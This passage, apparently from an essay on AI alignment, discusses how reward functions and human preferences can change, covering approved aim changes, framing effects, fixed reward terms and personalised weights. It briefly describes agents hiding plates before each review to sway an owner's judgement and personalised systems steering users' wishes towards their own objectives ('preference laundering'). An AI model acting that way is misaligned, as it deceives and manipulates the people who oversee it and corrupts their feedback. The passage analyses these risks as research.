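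People could also approve changes of aim separately from their feedback on behaviour. Carroll and colleagues suggest a formal basis for this, in which a person's reward function can also evaluate a change from one reward function to another. In the kitchen, comments on a recording would adjust the weights only slightly, and the owner would have to agree to a stated trade-off before any larger change, such as losing two deliveries to gain four points of tidiness. This would resolve the conflict over the task score, because the β step could then test new terms against the aim she had approved.

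But approval can itself result from influence. Once converted, Bob would approve of his conversion. The way a developer asks can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people judged the same medical treatment more favourably when they read about survival rates rather than death rates, and others in which people came to value an option more after choosing it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence people to express preferences that fit the model a learning algorithm assumes. A practical warning comes from the Reddit experiment, where an explicit request for honesty achieved almost nothing when training had rewarded something else.

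Holding some reward terms fixed avoids relying on anyone's current mood. Kim and colleagues do this with the reward for the chess move, and EvoRubric does it with its base criteria. A chatbot's developer could fix a term for honesty and let users change only the weights on length and tone. Flattery that contained no false statement could still get the full score on that term, and any error in a fixed term remains until someone revises it. The developer also has to decide which terms users may not change.

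Giving each user separate weights would stop one group's taste for flattery from affecting everyone else. But *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually shifts a user's wishes towards its own objectives while appearing to serve her.

Kanwal and Tran accept some influence on preferences, pointing out that schools and public health campaigns shape them on purpose. They argue that a system should keep changes in people's values coherent, reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded, bounded against manipulation and empowering. If the owner cares more about tidiness after seeing plates on the floor, her change is well grounded because she has learned something true. It isn't well grounded if she cares less because the agents hide the plates before each review. A developer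 couldn't distinguish these cases using only the comparisons she makes afterwards, and would also need a record of what she had seen before she changed her mind.
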